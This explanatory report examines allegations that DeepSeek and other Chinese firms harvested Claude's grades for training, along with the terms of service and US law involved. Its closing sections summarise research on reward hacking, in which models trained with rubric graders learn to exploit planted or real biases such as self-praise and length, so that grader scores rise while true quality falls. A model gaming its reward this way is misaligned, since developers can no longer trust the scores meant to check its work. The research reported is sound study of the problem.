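With groups of 16 answers, as in Gunjal and colleagues' experiments, the 150,000 exchanges would cover 9,375 prompts. With groups of eight, they would cover only 1,875 if each rubric had ten criteria and Claude judged one criterion at a time. But a single request can also ask for a ranking of all eight answers, and 150,000 such exchanges would cover 150,000 prompts. The 18,750 figure is therefore an estimate for the most common format, not a strict maximum.

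Published datasets of model grades are similar in size or larger. UltraFeedback has ratings for 255,864 answers, so 150,000 graded answers would be about 59 per cent as many. Gunjal and colleagues needed about 320,000 gradings for one pass through their medical prompts. But rubric training can start from very little data. *Enterprise Reinforcement Learning with Rubrics as Rewards* describes how Scale, an American data company, trained a small model on just 51 legal cases, using rubric scores as the reward in GRPO.

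Since DeepSeek had three targets, grading probably made up only part of the total. The table shows how much training three possible shares would support. Its last column assumes 2,048 gradings per training step, the batch size Bhattarai and colleagues needed.

| Share of exchanges that were grading | Answers graded | Prompts with eight answers each | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 150,000 | 18,750 | 73 |
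| One third | 50,000 | 6,250 | 24 |
| One tenth | 15,000 | 1,875 | 7 |

If used as a live reward, even the full 150,000 grades would run out after 73 steps of this size. That would be enough for small experiments, since Liu and colleagues used only 6,400 gradings in a complete run, and 150,000 would cover 23 such runs. A company training a leading model for thousands of steps would need far more.

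DeepSeek could have done much more with the same number of grades by using them as labels to train its own grader. Sun and colleagues built their surrogate of GPT-5.4 from 600 scores, and the CDRRM team trained its judge on 3,000 judgments. Even a tenth of DeepSeek's exchanges would supply 25 times as many grades as the surrogate used and five times as many as the CDRRM judge used. DeepSeek could also have used Claude to check how well its own grader was working, which takes even fewer grades. The volume therefore fits training or testing a grader better than a long run with Claude as the live reward, although Anthropic's phrase "reward model for reinforcement learning" suggests a live reward at least as strongly as it suggests training or testing a grader.

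Anthropic would not sell DeepSeek access to Claude, and DeepSeek is unlikely to have used fraudulent accounts to save money. At the price Liu and colleagues paid for GPT-4o, 150,000 gradings would cost about $430. Claude could cost several times as much, especially with long answers, but the bill would still be trivial for a company that trains large models.

### OpenAI's letter to Congress

Eleven days before Anthropic's statement, OpenAI made a similar accusation about its own models in a letter to the House of Representatives' select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. OpenAI also made the letter public, according to *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from the Washington think tank FDD.

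According to *OpenAI accuses DeepSeek of unfairly extracting results from US AI models*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, OpenAI said that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had disguised their access to its models, and that the employees had written code to collect outputs automatically. OpenAI believed DeepSeek was using the outputs to train the successor to R1. It had been worried about this for a year and had opened an investigation with Microsoft soon after R1 came out in early 2025.

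OpenAI's letter may refer to grades in one phrase, which describes training pipelines that include reinforcement-style preference optimisation. Any such method requires a judgement about which of several answers is better. OpenAI's models could have supplied those judgements, but they could also have written the answers while DeepSeek's own model, or a person, chose between them. The phrase therefore does not show that DeepSeek harvested grades.

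News reports made the connection with grading look closer than it was. The Reuters report *OpenAI says China's DeepSeek trained its AI by distilling US models* (Seetharaman and Arámburo, 2026) describes distillation as having an established model evaluate a newer model's answers. That description, which appears to be the reporters' own, fits training on grades well, but most distillation means copying the established model's answers.

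Google reported a campaign against its models in the same month. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, puts it at 100,000 queries to Gemini. DeepSeek's campaign, with 150,000 exchanges with Claude, was therefore not unusually small among those American companies were reporting at the time, though it was much smaller than Moonshot's and MiniMax's.

### The advisory of September 2026

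On 8 September 2026, three American government agencies repeated and extended the accusations. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say that these companies extracted billions of tokens from American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that distillation is the core of their development strategy.

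The agencies list nine kinds of material for DeepSeek, including legal specialisation, writing, agentic functions, question answering and "supervised fine-tuning optimization". The list does not include grading, rubrics or reward models. The agencies mention reinforcement learning only for Moonshot, Alibaba and MiniMax. The advisory therefore does not confirm the part of Anthropic's account about grades.

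It also has a problem with dates. The agencies write that DeepSeek distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Most of those models did not exist when DeepSeek released R1 and V3:

| Model | Release |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 |
| **DeepSeek-V3** | December 2024 |
| **DeepSeek-R1** | January 2025 |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | Spring 2025 |
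| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 |

The other two names on the agencies' list, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", do not exactly match any OpenAI product. They may refer to GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano, released in April 2025, though "GPT-4 Mini" could also mean GPT-4o mini, from 2024.

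Eight of the twelve models came out after R1, including all four Claude models, so those four could not have graded answers for the original R1. Three of the twelve came out in August or September 2025, too late for a campaign that ended in mid-2025.

The agencies may have used "R1" and "V3" loosely. DeepSeek released updated versions of both in 2025, including V3.1 in August, and some of these could have been trained on outputs from newer American models. That would explain part of the mismatch, but not why the list includes Claude Sonnet 4.5 when the campaign supposedly ended by mid-2025. These mistakes don't prove that DeepSeek left American models alone, but they make the advisory a poor guide to which model's outputs went into which DeepSeek model.

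Its list for Moonshot has a different oddity. It includes GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model that Moonshot could have downloaded without using OpenAI's API.

The agencies also call DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of data acquired through distillation. The figure does seem to cover only computing. Bloomberg reports that V3 took 2.8 million hours of processor time, which works out at $2 an hour. But a figure for computing alone would leave out the cost of data wherever the data came from, so the omission is not evidence that DeepSeek took data from American companies.

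The advisory's claims about Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, agree better with other evidence. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), the agencies say that by mid-2026 Z.AI had used Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 to develop its models' step-by-step reasoning. Anthropic described a campaign against Opus 4.8 in June with the same purpose. However, the two accounts may not be independent, since Anthropic says it shares its findings with the authorities.

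### Later reports of grading

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers campaigns by seven Chinese companies since the February statement. It attributes over 12.1 million exchanges to DeepSeek in 14 days of July, about 80 times the 150,000 in the earlier campaign.

Anthropic says in its new account that DeepSeek was collecting Claude's reasoning, and that DeepSeek also passed some of its customers' requests to Claude and kept the replies for training. Anthropic does not mention grading. If DeepSeek was still using Claude as a reward model, Anthropic either did not detect it or chose not to report it.

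Anthropic did report grading by two other companies. Zhipu had Claude judge models' outputs and also score and filter training data, which resembles the filtering described earlier. Grading was probably a small part of Zhipu's traffic. Anthropic attributes over 3 million exchanges to the company during ten days in June and says most of them were used to clean up reasoning Zhipu had already harvested.

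In a separate project before the release of GLM 5.3, Zhipu's researchers wrote security challenges and had the leading model from an American company other than Anthropic solve them, while Claude Opus 4.6 mainly evaluated and graded the solutions. The grades helped Zhipu decide which copied answers to trust, and its own model did not need to write any answers. Grades used this way would lose two of the advantages described above, correcting a rival model's own errors and going beyond imitation.

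The other company was Xiaomi, which makes phones as well as the MiMo models. Anthropic attributes to it over 400,000 exchanges during 20 days in March and April 2026. Xiaomi replayed its users' conversations through Claude to produce data for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and it had Claude judge the quality of some answers. Anthropic does not say how many answers Claude judged, or whether Xiaomi used the judgments as rewards.

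These cases make the February accusation more believable because they suggest that Chinese developers use Claude to grade training data. But they come from Anthropic too, and they don't show what DeepSeek did with its grades. Anthropic writes that its own research found large gains from distillation with fewer exchanges than these companies had harvested. That finding may not apply to DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges in February, because the smallest campaign for which Anthropic gives a total in September, Xiaomi's, had more than twice as many. The finding is also about distillation in general, not training on grades.

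### Replies and doubts

DeepSeek has not publicly answered the accusation about grading. It did not immediately reply to Bloomberg's questions about OpenAI's letter in February or to the Associated Press's questions about the advisory in September.

DeepSeek's researchers answered an earlier accusation. When *Nature* published their paper on R1 in September 2025, it also released their correspondence with the reviewers, in which they said that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that its base model had learned from web pages, some of which could contain text from other companies' models. This answer concerns copied text and predates Anthropic's accusation.

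DeepSeek's published methods also leave little obvious need for an outside grader. R1-Zero was trained on problems whose answers a program could check. The R1 paper describes a reward model for general questions, trained on pairs of answers that DeepSeek's own V3 had judged.

DeepSeek has also developed a rubric-based grader, DeepSeek-GRM, with researchers at Tsinghua University, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia. For each question, the grader writes its own principles and criteria, then uses them to judge the answers. When the 27-billion-parameter version judged each case 32 times and a second model helped combine the verdicts, it averaged 72.8 per cent on several benchmarks, compared with 71.3 per cent for GPT-4o.

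That lead is small, and it doesn't show how DeepSeek-GRM compares with Claude. A company might still want a better grader to train its own or check it for mistakes. Companies also choose what to disclose in their papers. Still, the papers make it less likely that DeepSeek depended on Claude for its rewards.

The Chinese government has replied more forcefully. The National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026) contains a translation of the commerce ministry's response to the advisory. The ministry called the accusations baseless and described distillation as a neutral method that companies everywhere use. It accused Washington of a double standard, saying that American developers had themselves disclosed extensive distillation of Chinese models. In AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026),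 a foreign ministry spokesperson attributes China's progress to its own technological strength.

The charge of a double standard has some basis. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* reports that Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination that his company xAI had trained models on OpenAI's outputs. But the ministry defended distillation in general, which Anthropic accepts as a legitimate method. Anthropic objects to fraudulent accounts and use without permission. The ministry gave no evidence that the accounts belonged to someone else.

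The companies making the accusations also stand to gain from them. DeepSeek gives away models that compete with those OpenAI and Anthropic sell. Anthropic used its statement to argue for export controls on advanced chips, which would hold DeepSeek back, and said that people who don't know about distillation wrongly take Chinese progress as proof that the controls have failed. The accusations may still be true, and Anthropic is one of the few organisations that could know who used Claude, but outsiders can't inspect the evidence and have to rely on an interested party. International Business Times UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026), which covers a newer accusation from October, notes that no independent party has published server logs, account records or training data that would establish the alleged campaigns.

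People who accept the accusations disagree about how much distillation achieves. In The Straits Times' *Anthropic says China’s AI tigers are copycats*, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations compares it to stealing the weights of America's best models. Anyone with a model's weights, or parameters, could run the original model, whereas a developer who collects outputs still has to train its own. The White House was more cautious in April 2026, when the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that distillation does not reproduce the full capabilities of American models but allows foreign companies to sell similar ones at a lower price, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

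Nobody has published a test of how much Claude's outputs helped DeepSeek, such as a comparison of two versions of a DeepSeek model, one trained with those outputs and one without. Claude's grades alone may offer little benefit now, since DeepSeek V4 Pro was almost as accurate as Claude Opus 4.7 in Peng and colleagues' comparison of graders. The gap may have been wider when DeepSeek sent its requests to Claude, but Anthropic has not said when that was or which of its models did the grading.

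## Where evaluation ends and extraction begins

"Extraction" and "theft" are common words for what DeepSeek allegedly did with Claude. They run together three different complaints. One is breach of contract, when a customer uses a model for something the provider's terms forbid. Another is deceptive access, for example through false names or stolen keys. The last is that a competitor copies an ability, so that its own model can do what the provider's model does. Anthropic accused DeepSeek of all three at once, but each can occur alone:

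- **Breach of contract.** A company that sells a chatbot opens a Claude account in its own name and has Claude write the chatbot's payment page. Read literally, Anthropic's terms forbid this, because the company is using Claude to build a competing product. The company deceives nobody, and its model learns nothing from Claude.
- **Deceptive access.** Someone uses a stolen API key to translate letters. They have never agreed to the provider's terms, and they copy no ability.
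- **Copying an ability.** Sun and colleagues made one of their surrogates from Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model whose licence lets anyone use and modify it. Anyone may copy its grading without an account or a false name.

### What the terms forbid

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, OpenAI's agreement for business customers and Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* all restrict both competing models and attempts to copy the service:

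| Terms | On competing models | On copying the service |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No access "to build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models" | No attempt to "reverse engineer or duplicate the Services" |
| OpenAI (May 2025) | No use of outputs to "develop artificial intelligence models that compete with OpenAI's products and services" | No "model extraction or stealing attacks" |
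| Google (April 2025) | No use of the service to "develop models that compete with the Services" | No attempt to "extract or replicate any component of the Services" |

OpenAI has since updated its business agreement, effective 1 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks changes to companies' terms. OpenAI's consumer terms, which took effect on the same day, still forbid using outputs to "develop models that compete with OpenAI". Google's *Generative AI Additional Terms of Service* (2023) once went further, barring customers from developing any "machine learning models or related technology", whether or not they competed with Google's.

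Neither Anthropic's commercial terms nor OpenAI's May 2025 agreement mentions grading another model's answers or using grades as a reward. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), which add rules for particular products, do not mention either practice. The general wording still covers grades. Anthropic defines outputs as "responses generated by the Services to Inputs", and a score is a response. Both companies let customers own their outputs, but a customer who owns a grade must still obey the restrictions on its use.

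It is less clear which models count as competing. Anthropic's *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?*, a help page, says customers need written permission to train or develop AI models with its services. It also says they may train models that don't compete with Claude, such as tools for sentiment analysis, summarisation or sorting content. It rules out general-purpose chatbots and models for open-ended text generation. A reward model falls between these groups because it outputs only a number but is usually used to train a chatbot.

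The same page prohibits "using Outputs as training targets for models". A training target is what a model learns to reproduce, so Claude's scores are targets when a rival trains a surrogate on them. In GRPO, the model never learns to produce a score, so a rival could argue that the prohibition doesn't apply. That argument probably fails for a competing model, because the commercial terms forbid using Claude to train one by any method.

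### Six uses of the same grader

The table below applies the terms to particular cases and estimates how much of the provider's judgement could reach the new model. It assumes 10,000 prompts with four answers each, as in the cost comparison above, and three passes through the prompts for live reward. It counts a pass-or-fail verdict as 1 bit and a score from 1 to 10 as 3.3 bits, the upper limits given earlier.

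| Use of the grades | Most the grades could pass on | Likely position under the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring a finished model on a public benchmark | Nothing | Probably allowed |
| Choosing one of eight checkpoints | 3 bits | Unclear |
| Fine-tuning only on answers that passed | 40,000 bits | Forbidden for a competing model |
| Live reward | About 400,000 bits | Forbidden for a competing model |
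| Training with an open grader that academics built on the provider's grades | Depends on the grades behind the open grader | Probably not covered |
| Training a narrow classifier on 3,000 verdicts | 3,000 bits | Allowed, with conditions |

A benchmark score doesn't affect the model if the developer only publishes it. OpenAI can hardly object to this use, because it released HealthBench with its own GPT-4.1 as the grader and used it to score other companies' models. Anthropic's wording gives it more grounds to object, since testing is part of building a product. Evaluation can also shape the next model through people's decisions. If the grader's rationales show that a model handles emergencies badly, the developer may collect more training data about emergencies.

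A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved partway through training. Using the grades to choose one of eight checkpoints takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits, so a team that did this every week for a year would receive at most 156 bits from the grader. Everything in the chosen checkpoint would still come from the rival's own training. But choosing which version to release is part of developing a model in the ordinary sense, so a strict reading of OpenAI's agreement would forbid even this.

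Filtering training data is also a choice among candidates, made 40,000 times instead of once, so it is hard to find a difference in kind between evaluation and training. A workable line is the point where grades start to determine individual training examples or updates. Picking a checkpoint would then still count as evaluation, but filtering training data would not. None of the three companies draws the line there in its restrictions.

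When the grades are used as live reward, training pushes the model towards the grader's standards, including its mistakes, as Liu and colleagues' comparison of graders suggested. If the result is a general-purpose chatbot, the developer has used the grader's outputs to train a competing model, even if it has not copied a sentence from them.

A rival can get much of the same benefit by downloading an open grader such as Prometheus, which passes on GPT-4's judgement without requiring an OpenAI account. Even if the rival has an account, OpenAI's May 2025 agreement defines outputs as responses to the customer's own inputs and excludes responses generated for other users. Under today's wording, the academics who published the grader would face more risk than the rival. Anthropic forbids customers to support anyone else's attempt to train a competing model, and a published grader could provide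 such support. OpenAI's agreement makes an exception for classifiers, but it ends when the developer distributes them.

The last case involves the most complete copying. Suppose a pharmacy chain has Claude decide whether 3,000 answers state the bleeding risk of taking ibuprofen with warfarin, then trains a small classifier on the verdicts to check the chain's own help line. The classifier learns the task almost entirely from Claude, yet Anthropic's help page allows tools of this kind. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement also allows models "primarily intended to categorize, classify, or organize data", as long as the customer doesn't distribute or sell them.

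The companies therefore restrict copying mainly when it helps a competitor. If a chatbot developer made the same classifier by the pharmacy's method but used its scores as rewards to train a chatbot, that use would probably break the terms. The developer might reply that a reward model is a classifier, and that keeping it in-house satisfies OpenAI's exception. At best, this would excuse making the reward model, but the chatbot would still be a competing model developed indirectly with OpenAI's outputs. The agreement does not specify how indirect the use must be to be allowed. OpenAI could also argue that a local copy of its grader is the product of "model extraction", which the agreement forbids separately.

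### Proprietary graders in published research

Researchers openly use other companies' models to supply rewards in training. Gunjal, Rezaei, Liu and their colleagues all did so in the experiments described earlier, with graders from OpenAI and, in Liu's case, also from Google. The models they trained were small and experimental, so they are unlikely to compete with ChatGPT. But they started from Qwen models, which belong to Alibaba, a competitor of OpenAI, and a company could apply the same published method to a much larger model.

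Alibaba's own researchers also use language models as judges. In *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on 10,000 factual questions with known answers and 10,000 mathematics problems. A correct factual answer may be worded differently from the answer key, so a language model, rather than a simple rule, compared the two and gave a reward of 1 if they were equivalent and 0 if not. Training with GRPO raised accuracy on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, from 18.9 to 23.6 per cent. A new method that also made the model begin some of its attempts with a direct answer raised it to 28.3 per cent.

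The answer key in this experiment determined what was correct, so the judge only had to recognise paraphrases of it and contributed little judgement of its own. A rival that bought such verdicts from a provider would break the same clause as one that asked whether a legal memorandum was persuasive, but it would obtain far less of the provider's judgement.

Commercial tools make the practice easy for people outside research. The documentation of Osmosis, a training platform, shows customers how to write a rubric in plain English and have GPT-5.2 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 turn it into a reward between 0 and 1. One example gives factual accuracy 40 per cent of the weight, completeness 30, clarity 20 and conciseness 10. Customers supply their own API key, so the provider's terms bind them, but the page on reward rubrics does not mention those terms. Anthropic's rules probably allow a customer to train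 an in-house summariser this way, but they prohibit training a general chatbot.

Neither Anthropic's commercial terms nor OpenAI's May 2025 agreement has a general exception for research. Read literally, OpenAI's ban on extraction attacks covers security studies such as JudgeStealer. Researchers can ask Anthropic for permission, since its help page allows for written exceptions.

### The law in the United States

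The provider's most direct claim against a customer is for breach of contract, although it may not be worth much money. Anthropic's terms exclude lost profits and cap each side's liability at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. For a customer who bought nothing but 150,000 grades at the GPT-4o price used earlier, the cap would be about $430.

The cap might not hold in every case. California law governs the contract for customers outside Europe, and the state's Supreme Court held in *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025) that a contract cannot limit liability for deliberate injury. But the court allowed such limits for a pure breach of contract. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement protects the provider better because it permits claims for lost profits when a customer breaks the restrictions on use, and it lifts the cap for wilful misconduct.

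Both companies can also suspend the customer's account and ask a court to order the customer to stop. For a provider that wants to prevent a competing model, this matters more than recovering a few hundred dollars. But a contract binds only those who agreed to it. If a rival gets its grades through a reseller, the reseller is the customer, and the provider may have no contract with the rival. Deceptive access can therefore weaken the provider's contract claim while strengthening its other legal claims.

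Copyright offers very little protection for grades. The US Copyright Office's rules exclude words and short phrases, so nobody owns the reply "7". A rationale might be long enough to qualify, but a federal appeals court ruled in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) that copyright requires a human author. Even if Anthropic or OpenAI held rights in a rationale, their terms would transfer those rights to the customer. Anthropic makes the transfer conditional on the customer obeying its terms, while OpenAI's May 2025 agreement does not. A rubric written by a person could qualify for copyright, but in grade harvesting the rival will often have written it.

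Trade secret law is a better fit for an ability, because it protects valuable information that the owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A model's parameters clearly qualify, but grader extraction doesn't reveal them. Individual grades are harder to claim as secrets because the provider sends them to customers, and Anthropic's terms classify inputs and outputs as the customer's confidential information. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act also permits reverse engineering, or working out how a product functions by studying it.

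Two points favour the provider. The act counts misrepresentation as an improper way of getting a secret, so using false accounts could turn lawful study into misappropriation. Bulk collection may also matter, even when each item is public. In *Compulife Software v. Newman* (2020), a federal appeals court held that using a program to take millions of insurance quotes from a public website could amount to misappropriation, even if no single quote was secret. It is uncertain whether a court would treat a provider's grading standards like a database of quotes, because the database already existed, whereas the model produces each grade on request, about an answer the customer supplies.

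Whether a rival breaks laws against unauthorised computer access depends mainly on how it got in. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that someone allowed to use a computer system does not violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act merely by using it for an improper purpose. A paying customer who trains a rival model on grades therefore probably does not violate the Act. The court left open whether a contract alone can put a system off limits, which matters for customers in countries where a provider refuses to sell. A rival that returns after the provider has expressly shut it out is in a weaker legal position. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), an appeals court found that a company violated the Act by continuing to access Facebook after Facebook had formally demanded that it stop and tried to block it.

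The American government's 2026 statements did not change these rules. Michael Kratsios's April memorandum and the three agencies' September advisory described distillation campaigns as a threat, but only a statute, or a regulation based on one, could make distillation illegal. For now, the provider's legal position is strongest against anyone who deceives it, weaker against an honest customer who breaks the terms, and weakest against someone who merely ends up with a similar ability.

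### The argument over theft

In February 2026, Google called model extraction followed by distillation "a form of intellectual property (IP) theft", according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. OpenAI's letter to Congress accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American companies' work. The economic argument behind these accusations applies to grades as well as answers. A provider spends heavily on expert labels, experiments and computing before its model grades well. If a competitor can get part of the result for a few hundred dollars, companies have less reason to invest.

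Anthropic also argues on its help page that a model trained on Claude's outputs won't have Claude's safeguards, and that Anthropic can't monitor how people use that model. This safety argument is less convincing for grades than for answers, because the effect of grades on safety depends on the rubric. In its constitutional training, Anthropic used a model's grades to make an assistant less harmful. A rival could do the same with Claude's grades, or it could use them to reward its model for obeying dangerous requests, if Claude agreed to grade by that standard.

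Calling the practice theft is also problematic, because theft normally deprives the owner of something, while the provider keeps its model and receives a fee for every grade. The customer often supplies both the answer and the rubric, and under the provider's own terms the customer owns the grade. "Theft" fits deceptive access better, since a company that lies about its identity obtains a service the provider had refused to sell.

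Critics reply that the providers built their models from other people's work. Computer Weekly notes that Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over more than seven million pirated books, and that music publishers are seeking $3 billion from the company over more than 20,000 songs. OpenAI faces 12 copyright cases in New York. Computer Weekly asked Anthropic, OpenAI and Google how their own use of others' material differed from what they accused Chinese companies of doing, but none replied before publication.

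Anthropic's past arguments would make a copyright claim awkward. It told the Copyright Office in 2023 that training analyses statistical relationships between words and has nothing to do with a work's expressive purpose. A rival that collects scores could make the same argument more strongly, since a score contains almost no expression to copy. But Anthropic's complaint against DeepSeek is based on its terms and on fraudulent accounts, whereas authors usually have no contract with a company that copies their books.

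Before the settlement in the lawsuit over pirated books, the judge ruled that training on books Anthropic had bought was fair use, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. By analogy, how a rival obtains its grades could matter more than the training itself. The providers' own conduct weakens their moral case, but it doesn't give a rival permission to use false accounts.

Restrictions could also burden people who don't plan to compete. If lawmakers defined distillation as training a model to reproduce another model's outputs, they would cover surrogates but miss live reward, where the rival's model never learns to reproduce a grade. A broader definition, such as using another model's outputs to improve a model, would cover live reward, but also a student who uses GPT-4o-mini to choose a checkpoint and a hospital that fixes its chatbot after a low HealthBench score. A rule against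 obtaining grades through false identities would avoid both problems, but it would not stop a competitor from harvesting grades in its own name.

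## What a copied grader passes on, and what it does to evaluation

A competitor that trains a model on harvested grades copies the grader's mistakes as well as its judgement. GRPO cancels an error that shifts the grades of all answers to a prompt by the same amount, but not one that varies from answer to answer.

Suppose a grader adds 0.05 to the score for every extra 100 words. The rival's model writes two equally good answers to the warfarin question, one 200 words longer than the other, and the grader gives the longer one 0.80 and the shorter one 0.70. Their advantages are +1 and −1, the same as if the longer answer were better. Over thousands of prompts, the model learns to write longer answers. If the grader also scores its own style higher, the rival's model drifts towards that style in the same way, even though it was never trained on a sentence the provider's model wrote.

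A grader's preference for whichever answer comes first has a different effect, because a model can't control where its answer appears. The preference makes some pairwise verdicts wrong, but those errors are mostly noise if the developer shuffles the order. A surrogate trained on the verdicts can still learn the preference, because its prompt shows which answer came first.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted biases in a grader to see which ones a model would find. One copy of Qwen3.5-27B scored answers against a rubric, and another added a bonus of 0.5 if the answer had a chosen feature. The team trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on these scores, and the model learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight runs, starting anywhere between step 68 and step 478. These are the HealthBench scores of the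 models that trained on medical conversations and exploited the bonus, with two for comparison:

| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| None | 42.8 |
| No planted bias | 47.4 |
| Bonus for particular words | 44.4 |
| Bonus for blessing the reader | 43.2 |
| Bonus for praising its own answer | 36.1 |

The self-praise bonus left the model worse than before training. Real biases probably do less damage in the same number of steps, because the bonus was 0.5, which is large when any answer scoring above 0.5 counted as a success. The model exploited a feature sooner if good answers already tended to have it, because training reinforced both together. This pattern is more likely to carry over to real biases than the amount of damage is. Length is probably one such feature, since complete answers are usually longer than incomplete ones.

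A surrogate has its own errors as well as those it copies from the provider's grader. The rival's model can exploit both, but only exploiting the copied errors will also raise its score with the provider's grader. An accurate surrogate therefore makes the provider's grader a less reliable test of the rival's model than a poor surrogate would.

### Errors among the best answers

Some errors matter much more than others. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, analyse an idealised form of reinforcement learning in which training multiplies the probability of an answer by a factor proportional to e^(u/β). Here u is the grader's score, and a smaller β, as in DPO, lets the model move further. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 before training, the average true quality afterwards is

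quality = ∫ q(u) · e^(u/β) du ÷ ∫ e^(u/β) du

Both integrals run from 0 to 1, and q(u) is the true quality of an answer that scores u, measured on the same scale. When β is 0.2, the factor is 148 times as large for the highest-scoring answer as for the lowest, so the grader's ranking of bad answers hardly matters. Three imaginary graders show the effect. Average quality before training is 0.50 in all three cases.

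| Grader | Moderate training (β = 0.2) | Strong training (β = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks every answer correctly | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Ranks the worse half in reverse order | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Ranks the better half in reverse order | 0.63 | 0.55 |

With the last grader, quality rises and then falls as training continues, while the grader's scores keep rising. This is over-optimization, the usual course of reward hacking. The formula assumes that equally good answers get equal scores, so it doesn't account for a preference for length or style. Such a preference could make the problem worse by giving a mediocre answer the highest score.

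Good answers are also the hardest to tell apart in practice. Zhang, Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 write a rubric for each prompt, then compare two answers and add criteria that distinguished them. The "good" answers came from Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite and the "great" ones from Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the most thorough version, GPT-4.1 repeated the comparison on the best of 16 answers from several strong models. The team then trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO, using GPT-4.1-mini as the grader.

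The table shows how often rubric scores led to the same choice of answer as GPT-4.1's judgment without the rubric, and how the trained models did in medicine. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which the trained model beat Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of the base model.

| Rubric | Agreement on strong answers | Agreement on weaker answers | Win rate | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 40.3% | 66.2% | 21.7% | 0.300 |
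| Refined on one good pair | 42.2% | 67.9% | 22.4% | 0.291 |
| Refined on one great pair | 45.8% | 66.7% | 26.5% | 0.316 |
| Refined on four great pairs | 49.2% | 68.9% | 31.4% | 0.335 |
| Refined on four varied great pairs | 47.9% | 69.8% | 34.4% | 0.351 |

Even the best rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1 on fewer than half of the pairs of strong answers, partly because ties counted as errors. In longer runs, models trained with first-draft or once-refined rubrics peaked early and then declined quickly. The most refined rubrics delayed this over-optimization until late in training but did not prevent it.

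GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the win rates. The team chose this so that differences in preferences between the rubric writer and the judge wouldn't blur the comparison, but it probably makes the gains look larger than they would with another judge. The HealthBench scores, which depend on criteria written by physicians, support the broad trend.

A poor rubric can make a grader less accurate than having no rubric. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* reports that GPT-4o picked the better of two difficult answers 55.6 per cent of the time without a rubric, 42.9 per cent with a rubric written from the question alone, and 67.6 per cent with the method from *Chasing the Tail*. A rival may therefore get bad training data if it collects grades that an excellent grader gave using a poor rubric.

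### Reward hacking under rubric grading

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tracked the decline during training by scoring the same answers with two graders every 20 steps. GPT-4o-mini supplied the rewards, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, served only as a check. The trained model was Qwen3-8B, and the test questions came from different collections than the training questions.

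In medicine, the scores from both graders rose at first. Claude's score peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's climbed to 72 per cent. The gap grew from 29 to 44 points. In science, Claude's score dropped from 67.5 per cent to about 46 per cent by step 600. If Claude were only a stricter grader, its score would have been lower throughout but would not have fallen while GPT-4o-mini's rose.

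Yang and colleagues reduced the damage by randomly leaving out 30 to 50 per cent of each rubric's criteria at every step, so that no shortcut earned points every time. In science, this raised Claude's average score over steps 400 to 600 from 50.4 to as much as 57.4 per cent. The best score during training hardly changed, and the model still fell 16.4 points from its peak.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) looked at which criteria a model learned to exploit. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger open-weight GPT-OSS-120B as the grader. Every 25 steps, they took the criteria for which the model had just begun to earn credit and asked GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 whether it deserved that credit. The table shows the share of these criteria, weighted by importance, for which all three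 rejected the credit.

| Training grader | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

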